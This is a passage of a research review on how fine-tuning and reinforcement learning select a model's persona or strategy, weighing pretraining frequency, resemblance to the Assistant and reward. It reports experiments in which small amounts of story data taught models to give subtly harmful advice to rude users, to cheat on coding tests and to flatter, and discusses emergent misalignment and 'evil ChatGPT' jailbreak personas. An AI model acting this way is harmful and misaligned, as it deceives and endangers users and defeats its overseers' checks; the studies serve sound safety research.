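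The two views also disagree about what happens once the model has learned both solutions well. Suppose that one persona appears in 10,000 passages and an equally simple one in 100,000, and that personas have thresholds like those for facts. Both personas are then common enough for the model to represent them well. On the frequency view, the model should still favour the more common persona by about 10 to 1 when the fine-tuning data fit both. If ease of representation matters instead, the model should have little preference, and which persona it adopts could depend on the pretraining seed.

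## The view that the closest match wins

Under the resemblance view, a model adopts a solution because of its similarity to something else, whereas frequency and ease of representation are properties of the solution alone. The view has two versions. In one, the model adopts the character that best fits the fine-tuning examples. In the other, it adopts the traits of whichever character is most like the persona being trained, usually the Assistant.

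Supporters of the frequency view can accept that a better fit to the examples outweighs frequency, because their claim is about cases where both characters fit equally well. In those cases, fine-tuning could still favor the character that more closely resembles the Assistant, so the closest-match view competes with the frequency view when "closest" means closest to the Assistant.

### Bees and crows

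*Story Imprinting* (September 2026) provides the main evidence. The researchers fine-tuned models on short synthetic stories with only human characters, then checked whether the Assistant showed the characters' habits in ordinary chats. In most experiments, each training example was a user's request for a story followed by the story, and the request never mentioned the habit.

In the central experiment, Kimi-K2.6 was fine-tuned on 8,000 stories. Half featured a helpful, polite adviser and half a rival type, such as a dismissive person who wants the conversation to end. In half the stories of each kind, someone tells this character not to do something, and the character responds with a harmless quirk. For example, the helpful adviser starts bringing up bees, and the dismissive person starts bringing up crows. A second dataset swapped the animals in case one quirk was easier to learn. Another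 language model then played a user who talked to the fine-tuned Assistant about things like a barbecue or bathroom tiles and, partway through, told it not to do something.

The Assistant showed the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The helpful adviser also had more influence than a sarcastic adviser, a saboteur, a peer and a polite person seeking help. The gap was smallest for the person seeking help, at about 30% versus 20%. The researchers call this pattern the affinity effect.

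Several kinds of frequency were equal in this design. Both characters appeared in 4,000 stories and showed their quirk in 2,000 of them, and swapping the animals cancelled out differences in how often bees and crows appear in pretraining text. Helpful advisers may still be more common in that text than dismissive ones, which could explain the Assistant's preference. But when the researchers used a system prompt to make the same fine-tuned models dismissive, the dismissive character's quirk became more common. The prompt didn't change the weights or the pretraining corpus, so corpus frequency alone cannot explain the reversal. The models had learned both quirks, and the active persona affected which one appeared. Prompts that made the models act as a saboteur or a peer had weaker effects and mostly just suppressed the helpful character's quirk.

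The effect also varied with how closely the Assistant resembled the rival. In another dataset, the rival was a helpful adviser who was sarcastic, used numbered lists and ended every reply in French. As system prompts gave the Assistant more of these features, it generally showed more of the rival's quirk and less of the ordinary adviser's.

None of this requires assistant training. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, which has had none, on the plain text of the stories. When they opened the prompt with sample dialogues featuring a helpful AI, the model favoured the helpful character's quirk in all five pairings. When the dialogues featured Fred, an irritable friend who would rather be watching TV, it favoured the quirks of the sarcastic and dismissive characters. Transfer was much weaker when they mixed the stories with text resembling pretraining data, so the effect may be small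 at the scale of a real corpus.

The model could also pick up traits that no character stated. In one set of stories, the helper gives good advice about spreadsheets, but its body language hints at dislike. After training on these stories, Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task with 16% probability, compared with 66% when the stories' body language suggested enjoyment and 43% when it was neutral. The preference extended to logic puzzles, which the stories never mentioned, so the model was doing more than repeating phrases.

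These results are hard to explain with the persona selection model, which treats fine-tuning examples as evidence about who the Assistant is. A story about two people in a kitchen offers little such evidence, and probably no character in the pretraining text answers a prohibition with facts about crows. The researchers suggest that the language model matches internal states instead. On this account, it learns to talk about bees when it is in a certain state just after the prohibition, and it does the same in a chat that produces a similar state. Whether the character is human or an AI seems to matter little, since stories about AIs did not transfer significantly better than stories about humans in preliminary experiments.

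### What counts as resemblance

Helpfulness and politeness are obvious similarities, because developers train the Assistant to have both traits. The researchers then used the affinity effect to look for less obvious ones. They wrote stories about a helper with a university's name on a sweatshirt or mug. They left the name blank until the end, then filled in either an elite university, such as Harvard or MIT, or a less selective one, such as Wichita State. This time, the quirk was to bring up otters or octopuses after someone says they are confused.

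GPT-4.1 adopted the elite helpers' quirk in 49.6% of conversations and the other helpers' in 21.7%. The figures for Kimi-K2.6 were 44.7% and 13.0% after one pass through the data. Beliefs also shifted. GPT-4.1 took the future-focused side in 54.8% of its answers to open questions when elite characters argued for putting future generations first and the others argued against it, compared with 21.1% when the characters swapped positions.

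The difference disappeared when the researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 with a learning rate five times higher and a batch size twice as large. The Assistant then showed the two quirks in 26.5% and 23.3% of conversations. These settings don't always remove affinity, because the experiment with bees and crows used them on the same model and still found it. A name on a sweatshirt may be too weak a resemblance to have an effect under these settings. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the learning rate had little effect on how far a trait spread between topics for a given level of learning, but it may have more effect on which of two characters influences the model.

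The university result is also weaker evidence for the resemblance view than it looks. The researchers infer that the Assistant resembles people from elite universities because those characters influence it more, so the result cannot also show that resemblance causes the influence. ChatGPT often answers "MIT" when asked where it would have studied, which is slight independent evidence of the resemblance. The two groups of names almost certainly differ in frequency too, since far more is written about Harvard than about Wichita State. Comparing a small, highly selective college with a famous but less selective state university would help separate prestige from frequency.

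Other experiments suggest that a match in subject matter or style is not enough. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that fine-tuning on relevant human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. They conclude that the format or the machine-written phrasing plays an important role. Phrasing seems to fit the story experiments better than format does, because language models wrote all of those stories, which looked nothing like a chat.

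*Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating* reports on student models fine-tuned on answers that models such as Claude had written in the style of a rival such as Gemini. Across 36 of these runs, students claimed the identity of the writer's model family 17.7 percentage points more often than students trained on human text did. Their tendency to claim the imitated family's identity changed little. If the students were matching something in the text, it wasn't the style that the writers had tried to copy.

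### A hundred stories of sabotage

*Story Imprinting* also tested how rare a behaviour can be and still spread. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, in 100 of which (1.7%) a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The resulting Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, it gave harmful advice to rude users in 0.9% of conversations. In Kimi-K2.6, increasing the number of sabotage stories from 100 to 2,000 raised the rate of harmful advice to rude users from 18.6% to 59.9%.

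This dose was set in fine-tuning, so it does not show how many saboteurs a pretraining corpus would need. Nobody insults the helper in the other 5,900 stories, so every insulted helper in the dataset responds with sabotage, and the result does not show a rare response beating a common one. A closer test of frequency would add thousands of stories in which the helper takes the insult calmly.

The 16% may also be too high, because some of the harmful advice could come from an Assistant that abandons its earlier warning to placate an angry user. In a stricter test, the insult had nothing to do with the advice, and the user then asked neutrally about a safe and an unsafe option. GPT-4.1 almost never recommended the unsafe option after training on 100 sabotage stories, but after training on 2,000 it did so 8.4% to 64.4% of the time, depending on the scenario.

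### Distance from the default persona

Resemblance may also affect how broadly a behaviour spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that a default persona, the helpful assistant that appears when a model has no special instructions, influences behaviour under every system prompt, and that each prompt adds a local persona on top. In this model, fine-tuning changes the shared default persona if the training prompt's persona is close to it, so the behaviour spreads, but the change mostly stays local if the two are far apart.

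They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under 15 system prompts to do each of four things: mention goblins, reason briefly, praise a user's arithmetic, and cheat on coding tests. For each of the 120 resulting models they calculated

narrowness = rate of the behaviour under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

with a relative measure of length for brief reasoning. Before fine-tuning, they had also measured the distance between the model's average activations under the training prompt and those with no system prompt. Greater distance went with narrower generalisation, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, for example.

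The goblins come from a real case. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors involving creatures while training an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the habit of using them spread from there.

Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance directly. They trained Qwen3-4B to respond to web text under a prompt for a playful, nerdy mentor as it would with no prompt, which reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they then taught the model to cheat on coding tests under the mentor prompt, narrowness was −0.1 points instead of 18.5, so the cheating was just as common under other prompts. Narrowness fell much less for goblins, from 61.9 to 51.3. In a control, training the model to treat two unrelated prompts alike left the mentor's distance almost unchanged but still reduced the narrowness of sycophancy from 26.0 to 16.9.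 Extra training therefore seems to broaden some behaviours without bringing the personas closer, although matching the mentor to the default reduced the narrowness of sycophancy much further, to 5.6.

In the other direction, penalising changes to the model's responses when it had no system prompt kept the trained behaviour tied to the training prompt, much as Soligo and colleagues' penalty kept bad advice within medicine. In Qwen3-4B trained under the helpful-assistant prompt, the penalty reduced goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly. A version for reinforcement learning reduced cheating on coding problems from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, while preserving most of the model's accuracy gains.

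A simpler explanation is that a distinctive prompt makes a good cue. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* warns that any consistent pattern in the training data, such as a fixed system prompt, can teach a model to show a behaviour only when the pattern is present. If this were the full explanation, an arbitrary phrase should work as well as a persona. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama on risky financial advice under several fixed prompts, then asked it general questions. When the training prompt gave a meaningless session number, 57.1% of answers were misaligned under that prompt and 48.8% under others. When it described a homunculus, an artificial being made by alchemy, the figures were 67.0% and 27.7%. The persona confined the behaviour much better than the number did, which favours the persona explanation, though the comparison covers only a few prompts.

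### When familiarity counts against a persona

Fine-tuning data that resembles the Assistant does not always favor the ordinary Assistant. In an online discussion of emergent misalignment, one commenter reversed the usual frequency argument. Recent pretraining text contains many conversations with chat assistants, so the model can predict their usual behavior well. Fine-tuning examples of an assistant behaving strangely are therefore strong evidence that the speaker is not an ordinary assistant.

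The odds formula shows how this could work. Suppose one model was trained on few examples of assistants and gives them a 1 in 20 chance of slipping a vulnerability into a program, while another was trained on many and gives them a 1 in 1,000 chance. Both give a malicious character a 1 in 2 chance. Each insecure program then multiplies the odds of malice by 10 in the first model and by 500 in the second. Even if the odds in favour of the ordinary Assistant start at 1,000 to 1 in the first model and 100,000 to 1 in the second, two insecure programs bring the second to 2.5 to 1 in favour of malice, while the first needs three to reach even odds. The Assistant's greater frequency raises only the starting odds, but the lower probability of insecure code that comes with it increases the shift towards malice from every example.

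This effect depends on data that fit the ordinary Assistant badly, so the argument explains how fine-tuning can move a model away from a familiar persona, but not which of several equally good alternatives the model adopts.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning does drive models away from the Assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* compared misaligned models with controls and found that the feature whose activity fell most was associated with an assistant-like manner. On web text, this feature is most active on instructional explanations. Strengthening it brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model. Vetter and colleagues likewise found that misalignment training suppressed features for the assistant's identity in four open models.

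Making the behaviour less surprising also seems to limit its spread. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes adding an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, so that the examples look like obedience. The paper suggests that this reduces the pressure on the model to express the trait generally. The security-course control in the insecure-code experiment may work the same way. Part of the benefit could come from the fixed prompt acting as a cue, but this is unlikely to explain all of it, because only prompts with an appropriate meaning were effective.

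However, how surprising the training data is does not reliably predict how widely the learned behaviour generalises. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily than unsafe advice, although flattery is surely closer to how an assistant normally behaves. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* lists as an open question whether training data must be sufficiently surprising to the base model to cause emergent misalignment, and whether anyone can quantify this.

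Another commenter also explained emergent misalignment by what the model saw in pretraining, but proposed that safe behaviour is rare in that text and so easily eroded by further fine-tuning, rather than that the model has seen many well-behaved assistants. The controls fit the erosion explanation less well, since training on secure code should also have eroded safe behaviour and did not. A cleaner test would fine-tune two models on the same insecure code, one pretrained on text from before chat assistants became common and one on text from after. If familiarity with well-behaved assistants makes the insecure code stronger evidence, the newer model should need fewer examples to become misaligned.

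### Which characters are available

Supporters of the frequency view can reply that the model picks the closest match from a set of candidates, and that frequency in pretraining determines which candidates are in the set. A model can match the Assistant to a dismissive adviser only if it has learned from text what dismissive people are like. Nadaf's finding that a persona subspace is present before harmful fine-tuning is consistent with this reply.

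The commenter's account of emergent misalignment also gives frequency and closeness separate roles. A model that concludes it is not an ordinary assistant could adopt almost any persona, but abandoning the chat persona would be a large change after so much training. A smaller change that still explains the data is the "evil ChatGPT" that people coax out of chatbots and post online. Vetter and colleagues found that misalignment training strengthened features for such jailbreak personas, as well as for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. On this account, the evil chatbot is available because people have posted many examples of it, and the model adopts it because it is close to the Assistant.

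The reply is reasonable, but it concedes a lot. If frequency only determines which characters a model knows, the more common of two well-learned personas has no advantage, much as the ease view predicts. To defend the stronger claim, supporters would need to compare two characters who resemble the Assistant equally and differ only in how often they appeared in pretraining. The story experiments varied resemblance and kept the number of fine-tuning stories equal, so they cannot show how pretraining frequency matters when resemblance is equal.

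## The view that reward picks the strategy that works

The evidence for the other three views comes mostly from supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the answers itself, so a strategy it never tries cannot earn a reward. On the reward view, the prior therefore limits which strategies training can find, and the reward determines which of those the model keeps.

Most of the research concerns mathematics and similar tasks, where software can check the final answer. In GRPO, a popular algorithm for such tasks, the model answers each question several times. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

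### A common strategy and a better one

Suppose a model has two strategies for a type of problem. It uses the common one 90% of the time and succeeds with it 40% of the time. It uses the other only 10% of the time but succeeds with it 80% of the time. Its average success rate is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44. The simplest kind of training gives each strategy a score, with higher scores meaning higher probabilities, and at each step changes the score by

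change = step size × probability × (success rate − average success rate)

The term in brackets is the strategy's advantage. With the step size left out, the common strategy's score changes by 0.9 × (−0.04) = −0.036 and the better one's by 0.1 × 0.36 = +0.036. The common strategy produces 36 of every 44 correct answers, but its score falls from the first step because it does slightly worse than average.

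The worse strategy is still more common for a while. With very small steps, the two strategies become equally likely once the step sizes add up to 16.6. If the better strategy had started at 1%, the total would be 135, about eight times as much, because a strategy that the model rarely samples gets smaller updates.

Other algorithms depend less on the starting probability. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) analyses an idealised form of training that multiplies each strategy's probability by exp(time × success rate) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The ratio of the better strategy's probability to the common one's is then (1 ÷ 9) × exp(0.4 × time). The two become equally likely at time 5.5. If the better strategy starts at 1% rather than 10%, this happens at time 11.5, only about twice as long.

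Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the best possible result of training with such a penalty. For two strategies, it comes to

log final odds = log starting odds + (difference in success rates) ÷ β

where β is the weight of the penalty. This has the same form as the odds formula for fine-tuning, with reward in place of likelihood. In the example, the common strategy would stay ahead at the optimum only if β were above 0.18. Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as a typical value, at which a difference of 0.22 percentage points in success would be enough to overturn odds of 9 to 1. If training runs long enough to reach the optimum, then, the starting frequency hardly matters unless the strategies are almost equally successful.

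### How the common strategy can hold on

Training may stop long before that. The common strategy can also gain at first if the model has a worse one. Suppose that half the model's answers use a strategy that always fails, 45% use the common strategy and 5% use the better one. Average success is 22%, and both working strategies do better than that. The common one's score rises by 0.081 and the better one's by only 0.029, so the gap widens. Once the failing strategy has nearly disappeared, average success passes 40% and the common strategy's score starts to fall.

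Chen and colleagues call this early period an entanglement stage. They prove that the better strategy eventually wins, but their upper bound on the time this takes grows faster than exponentially as that strategy becomes rarer. In their experiments, on tasks such as reaching a target number by addition and subtraction, trained models shifted towards methods with higher success rates. Each method's success rate often stayed about the same, which means that much of the improvement came from choosing better methods.

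Chance also favors the common strategy. The calculations above use exact averages, but GRPO estimates them from a few answers. A group of eight answers contains no example of a 10% strategy 43% of the time, and no example of a 1% strategy 92% of the time. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, gives these figures for rare correct answers. Training with exact averages would always make such answers more likely, but Zhou argues that in practice, updates from other questions can make them disappear before the model has received enough reward for them.

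### Experiments with known mixtures

Researchers have studied how frequency and reward interact by pretraining small models on data mixtures they designed. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained models to multiply a long list of 1s and −1s. Some training examples gave the answer immediately, and the rest worked it out one number at a time. The models could learn the step-by-step method, but when they answered immediately they could only guess.

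After pretraining, the models used the step-by-step method about as often as it appeared in the data, as the frequency view would predict. When step-by-step examples made up 25% of the data and the model always wrote its most probable next symbol, it gave short answers that were right only half the time. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 100% almost immediately. For a simplified version of the task, the researchers prove that the number of training rounds needed grows only with log((1 − p) ÷ p), where p is the share of step-by-step examples. The worked example shows why, since if each round trained the model only on its own correct answers, the better strategy's odds would double each time, raising its share from 10% to 64% in four rounds.

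Here the reward quickly overrode frequency, but one method worked perfectly and the other not at all. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, studied a closer contest. They pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and up to three sets of worked problems, each with a recognisable format:

| Dataset | Number of problems | Format of the solutions |
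|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | Code |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Code, in a different style |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Ordinary language |

They then used reinforcement learning on school-level word problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Whatever the pretraining mixture, the models soon wrote almost all their answers in a single format, usually the one that had been most accurate after pretraining. A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets switched to TinyGSM's format during its first pass through the problems, which was also when its accuracy rose most. With a penalty ten times as heavy, the model kept some ordinary-language answers and reached about the same accuracy, which is what the formula with β would suggest.

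Two runs with the smaller model settled on different answer formats. One model was pretrained on TinyGSM and four passes through OpenMathInstruct1. It first wrote 62% of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but it moved to TinyGSM's, which was more accurate. The other model was pretrained on eight passes through OpenMathInstruct1. Its starting shares were similar and TinyGSM's format was again more accurate, but it settled on OpenMathInstruct1's and ended up less accurate than the first model. The researchers call this a failure of reinforcement learning.

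The number of pretraining examples explains both results, at least if each corpus contained one pass through TinyGSM, while the starting shares and starting accuracies do not. Four passes through OpenMathInstruct1 come to 7.2 million examples, fewer than TinyGSM's 12.3 million, and eight passes come to 14.4 million. In both runs the format with more examples became dominant, even though going from four passes to eight barely changed the models' initial answers. More pretraining on a format may help the model improve faster in that format during reinforcement learning.

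That comparison covers two runs, though, and the number of pretraining examples does not predict the format in others. The small model pretrained on all three sets settled on TinyGSM's format, although OpenMathInstruct2 was slightly larger. The 1-billion-parameter model, pretrained on the same mixture, ended up with ordinary language, which was its rarest format at the start of fine-tuning and less accurate than TinyGSM's. The larger model probably had more room to improve in ordinary language. A strategy's initial success rate can therefore be a poor guide to whether the model will end up using it.

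### Different strategies for different problems

In those experiments, the model could use any format for any problem. If different strategies suit different problems, reinforcement learning can keep more than one. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested this in *Select and Improve*, using arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, wrapping round to 0 after 10. They replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols so that the model could not rely on ordinary arithmetic. In half the problems, the model had to find the result of a series of operations, which suits working forwards. In the other half, it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which suits working backwards.

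They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 problems of two to five steps, solved forwards, backwards, or with a random choice between the two. They then used reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps. Accuracy on these longer problems changed as follows:

| Solutions in fine-tuning | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
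| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that had learned both strategies took about 40 training steps to match them to the right problems. The others never learned the strategy they lacked. The backwards-only model got much better at finding starting numbers, but it made no progress on the other kind of problem.

The researchers also ran reinforcement learning on problem sets in which 75% or 90% of the problems suited forward reasoning. The model used forward reasoning in about the same proportion and remained almost perfect overall, so it kept using the other strategy even when only one problem in ten needed it. It had learned which strategy each problem needed, although the totals alone could suggest that training had amplified the common one. However, both strategies were equally common in the fine-tuning examples, so the experiment does not show what happens to a strategy that starts out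 rare.

### What the starting model must be able to do

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, asked what a model needs before reinforcement learning can help. Qu distinguished being able to carry out each step of a solution from being able to produce a complete solution at least occasionally. The test used two operations on five-digit strings. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit, wrapping around from 9 to 0. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one of each kind.

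Qu gave three small models different supervised training, then the same 150 updates of GRPO, rewarding only fully correct solutions. The table shows the share of new problems each model solved on a single attempt, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both operations, never combined | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% |
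| The same, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 54.8% → 97.9% |
| The same, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 19.2% → 86.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

The models in the top row performed each operation almost perfectly on its own. Before reinforcement learning, none of them solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts, and the two Qwen models never improved. Gemma did improve, but it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and these rare successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

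A model that can carry out each part of a strategy may therefore still gain nothing from reinforcement learning if it never combines them. A small amount of supervised training can change that. For personas, this suggests that reward will not reinforce a character that the model could play but never does in the situations it is trained on. The effect depends on how often the model samples that character during reinforcement learning, which may be very different from how often the character appeared in the pretraining corpus.

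### Can reinforcement learning create new strategies?

If reinforcement learning can only choose among strategies the model already has, pretraining determines the whole range of outcomes. Yue and colleagues, whom Qu cites, found evidence for this view when they gave models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but their starting models often caught up given enough attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a small case in which reinforcement learning corrected a Qwen model's answers to 29 word problems, and the original model solved each one within 64 attempts.

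Liu argues mathematically that if each strategy can solve some problems that no other can, any gain in average first-attempt accuracy must lower the success rate on at least one problem, because probability given to one strategy has to come from another. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier". However, the proof assumes a fixed set of strategies with fixed success rates, so it applies only to selection among existing strategies and does not rule out that training could add a strategy or improve one.

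The best evidence for this view comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a small model on a puzzle with known rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as replacing "dff" with "b". Every pretraining example applied one rule at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a string to a single letter within 256 tokens. The harder strings could not be reduced one rule at a time within that limit, so the model had to combine several rules into one valid shortcut to solve them.

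On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved no problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts. The researchers knew all the rules, so they could confirm that each shortcut was valid. The shortcuts overtook single steps after about 12,500 rounds of training, once the model had become better at single steps.

They found the same in Qwen3-4B with simplified logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024. On seven of nine circuits, the trained model also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required. The length limit made these problems hard, so the starting models might have solved more with longer answers. Even so, the shortcuts were procedures that the models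 had not been shown.

These results are compatible with the rule that reinforcement learning rewards only what the model samples. The probabilities change during training, so a model can begin to sample a shortcut that it didn't sample at the start, once it carries out the parts more reliably. In the string puzzle, easier problems made up 60% of the training set and supplied rewards along the way. But Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that their model, which could already solve the individual problems, learned to solve chains of three to five linked problems only if fine-tuning had included chains of two.

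Abdulsalam and colleagues also found that models developed more shortcuts when the pretraining data contained more of the rewrites that shorten a string. They then trained a model on a corpus where these rewrites were just as frequent overall but followed one another less often, and it formed few shortcuts. The total count mattered less than whether the steps appeared in sequence. Similarly, recall depends more on text that mentions Dante and Florence together than on text that mentions them separately.

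Evidence from a larger model is mixed. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning on 120 competition math problems. Training raised first-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then let the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. This raised accuracy to 18.4%, achieving about nine-tenths of the gain from training. Just making the original model begin with "Alright" produced 35% of the gain.

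Most of the trained model's ability was therefore already present in the original. But making the original model favour its most likely answers more strongly did not reproduce the gain, so reinforcement learning had done more than amplify what was already common. It had changed a few decisions that affected everything written afterwards. It had also removed some useful variety. With 256 attempts, the combined system solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%.

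### Rewards that fit two strategies equally well

A reward that checks only the final answer is the same for two characters who solve the problem equally well. The difference in their success rates is zero, so the formula with β leaves the odds where they started. The reward view then can't predict which character the model adopts, and the other views have to explain it. The model may adopt the easier one, for example, since GPT-2 favoured cues that were easier to extract when it was trained with reinforcement learning.

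Chance can also turn a moderate preference into a complete one. Suppose each round of training imitates a limited sample of the model's own successes. One of two equally good strategies will be over-represented by chance, the next round will start from that imbalance, and eventually only one strategy will remain. In this simple case, the probability that a strategy is the one left equals its starting share, so a strategy that starts at 90% should remain in 90% of runs. Because each run would end with only one strategy, it would take repeated runs to estimate the starting shares.

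Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that GRPO and two related algorithms concentrate nearly all of a model's probability on one strategy per question, under certain conditions on the learning rate and the length of answers. They define a strategy as a group of answers whose probabilities rise and fall together during training. They also show that a penalty for moving away from the starting model cannot prevent this concentration when one strategy's reward is sufficiently higher than the others'. To counter this, they prompt the model with different methods during training and balance how fast each one grows.

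Random rewards are the extreme case, because they carry no information about which strategy is better. According to the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. One explanation is that the algorithm's limit on the size of each update amplified the model's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, perhaps because they had no equally useful habit to amplify.

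But Qwen may also have seen the test in pretraining. Given the first 60% of a problem, it reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a test free of this contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Other researchers found that the limit's effect was too small to explain the gains, and that some models outside the Qwen family improved too. The result is therefore weak evidence that an uninformative reward amplifies whatever was common in pretraining.

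## Whether narrow fine-tuning selects a persona at all

The frequency view assumes that fine-tuning selects a persona. If training on insecure code or bad medical advice changes a model without making it adopt a coherent character, then how often each character appeared in pretraining cannot explain the change. Several studies from 2026 raise this doubt about emergent misalignment, which supplies much of the evidence for persona selection.

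### Answer length and format

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether the misalignment lasts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on sound answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. The first phase made the model broadly misaligned. About 40 sound answers were enough to reverse this, and the second round of risky advice did not bring the misalignment back. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again.

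This weakens the argument that OpenAI's quick repair of a misaligned model showed that the ordinary Assistant was still easy to reach, because a difference in length may be enough to produce a quick repair. Rao and colleagues also looked for the abrupt turn in the adapter's weights that earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. They saw one at about step 200, but behaviour did not change at that point, and the turn did not recur in later phases. They produced emergent misalignment without difficulty and don't conclude that it is absent. Their results cover mainly one model and one dataset, and bear more on how misalignment goes away than on why it is broad.

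The format of the training data also affects how much misalignment results. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) prepared the same harmful content as advice and as code. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average.

### Distance from the training prompts

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training prompts to similar prompts. Before fine-tuning, they ran 822 user prompts through each model and measured the distance between its activations for each prompt and its average activations for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, another model scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of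 model and dataset. In the original models, the correlation was −0.07.

The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how predictable individual answers are. The researchers averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, which reduces noise, and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, although many other layers gave similar results.

They then compared four models trained on insecure code with the same models told to be evil in a system prompt. The correlation averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 under the evil prompt, so they conclude that fine-tuning does not give a model a general evil persona. But the correlation under the evil prompt varied widely between models, from +0.69 in Gemma to −0.66 in Olmo, which is about the same as Olmo's after fine-tuning. An instruction to be evil also applies equally to every question. If fine-tuning leaves a distribution over personas,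 as Marks and colleagues expect, and an evil persona is more likely to appear when a prompt resembles the training data, the persona account predicts the same correlation with distance.

Another of their results is harder to reconcile with a stable character. They added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question, which left its meaning unchanged. The average harmfulness of the answers varied widely between versions of the same question, with a spread of 52 to 74 points depending on the model. At least some of the behaviour therefore depends on details of the prompt that are unrelated to character.

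If distance from the training prompts is what matters, making a persona more common in pretraining should have little direct effect. The pretraining corpus would still have an indirect effect, because it shapes which prompts the model represents as similar.

### Blurred characters

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had four models play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and answer a 30-item questionnaire on moral values in each role. Each model answered every item ten times per character. They tested the original models and versions fine-tuned on insecure or secure code.

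Training on insecure code pushed the answers towards the ends of the 0-to-5 scale. GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Repeated answers also became less consistent. Stability, measured as the inverse of their average standard deviation, fell by 75% on average after insecure code and by 60% after secure code.

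Most of the lost stability therefore came from fine-tuning on code of any kind, but the largest swings were specific to insecure code. GPT-4o's ratings for the same character and item differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases after fine-tuning on insecure code, and in only two after secure code. A general loss of ability does not explain this, since the same model scored 300 out of 300 on a lookup task with the same answer format.

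The evidence from the model's activations is weaker. In Qwen3-235B, Costa and Vicente estimated how many independent directions the activations for 1,000 characters effectively use. In the final layer, this number was 10.5% lower after fine-tuning on insecure code than in the original model, about seven percentage points more than the change after secure code. Averaged over all layers, the two kinds of code differed by only half a point, and each had one training run.

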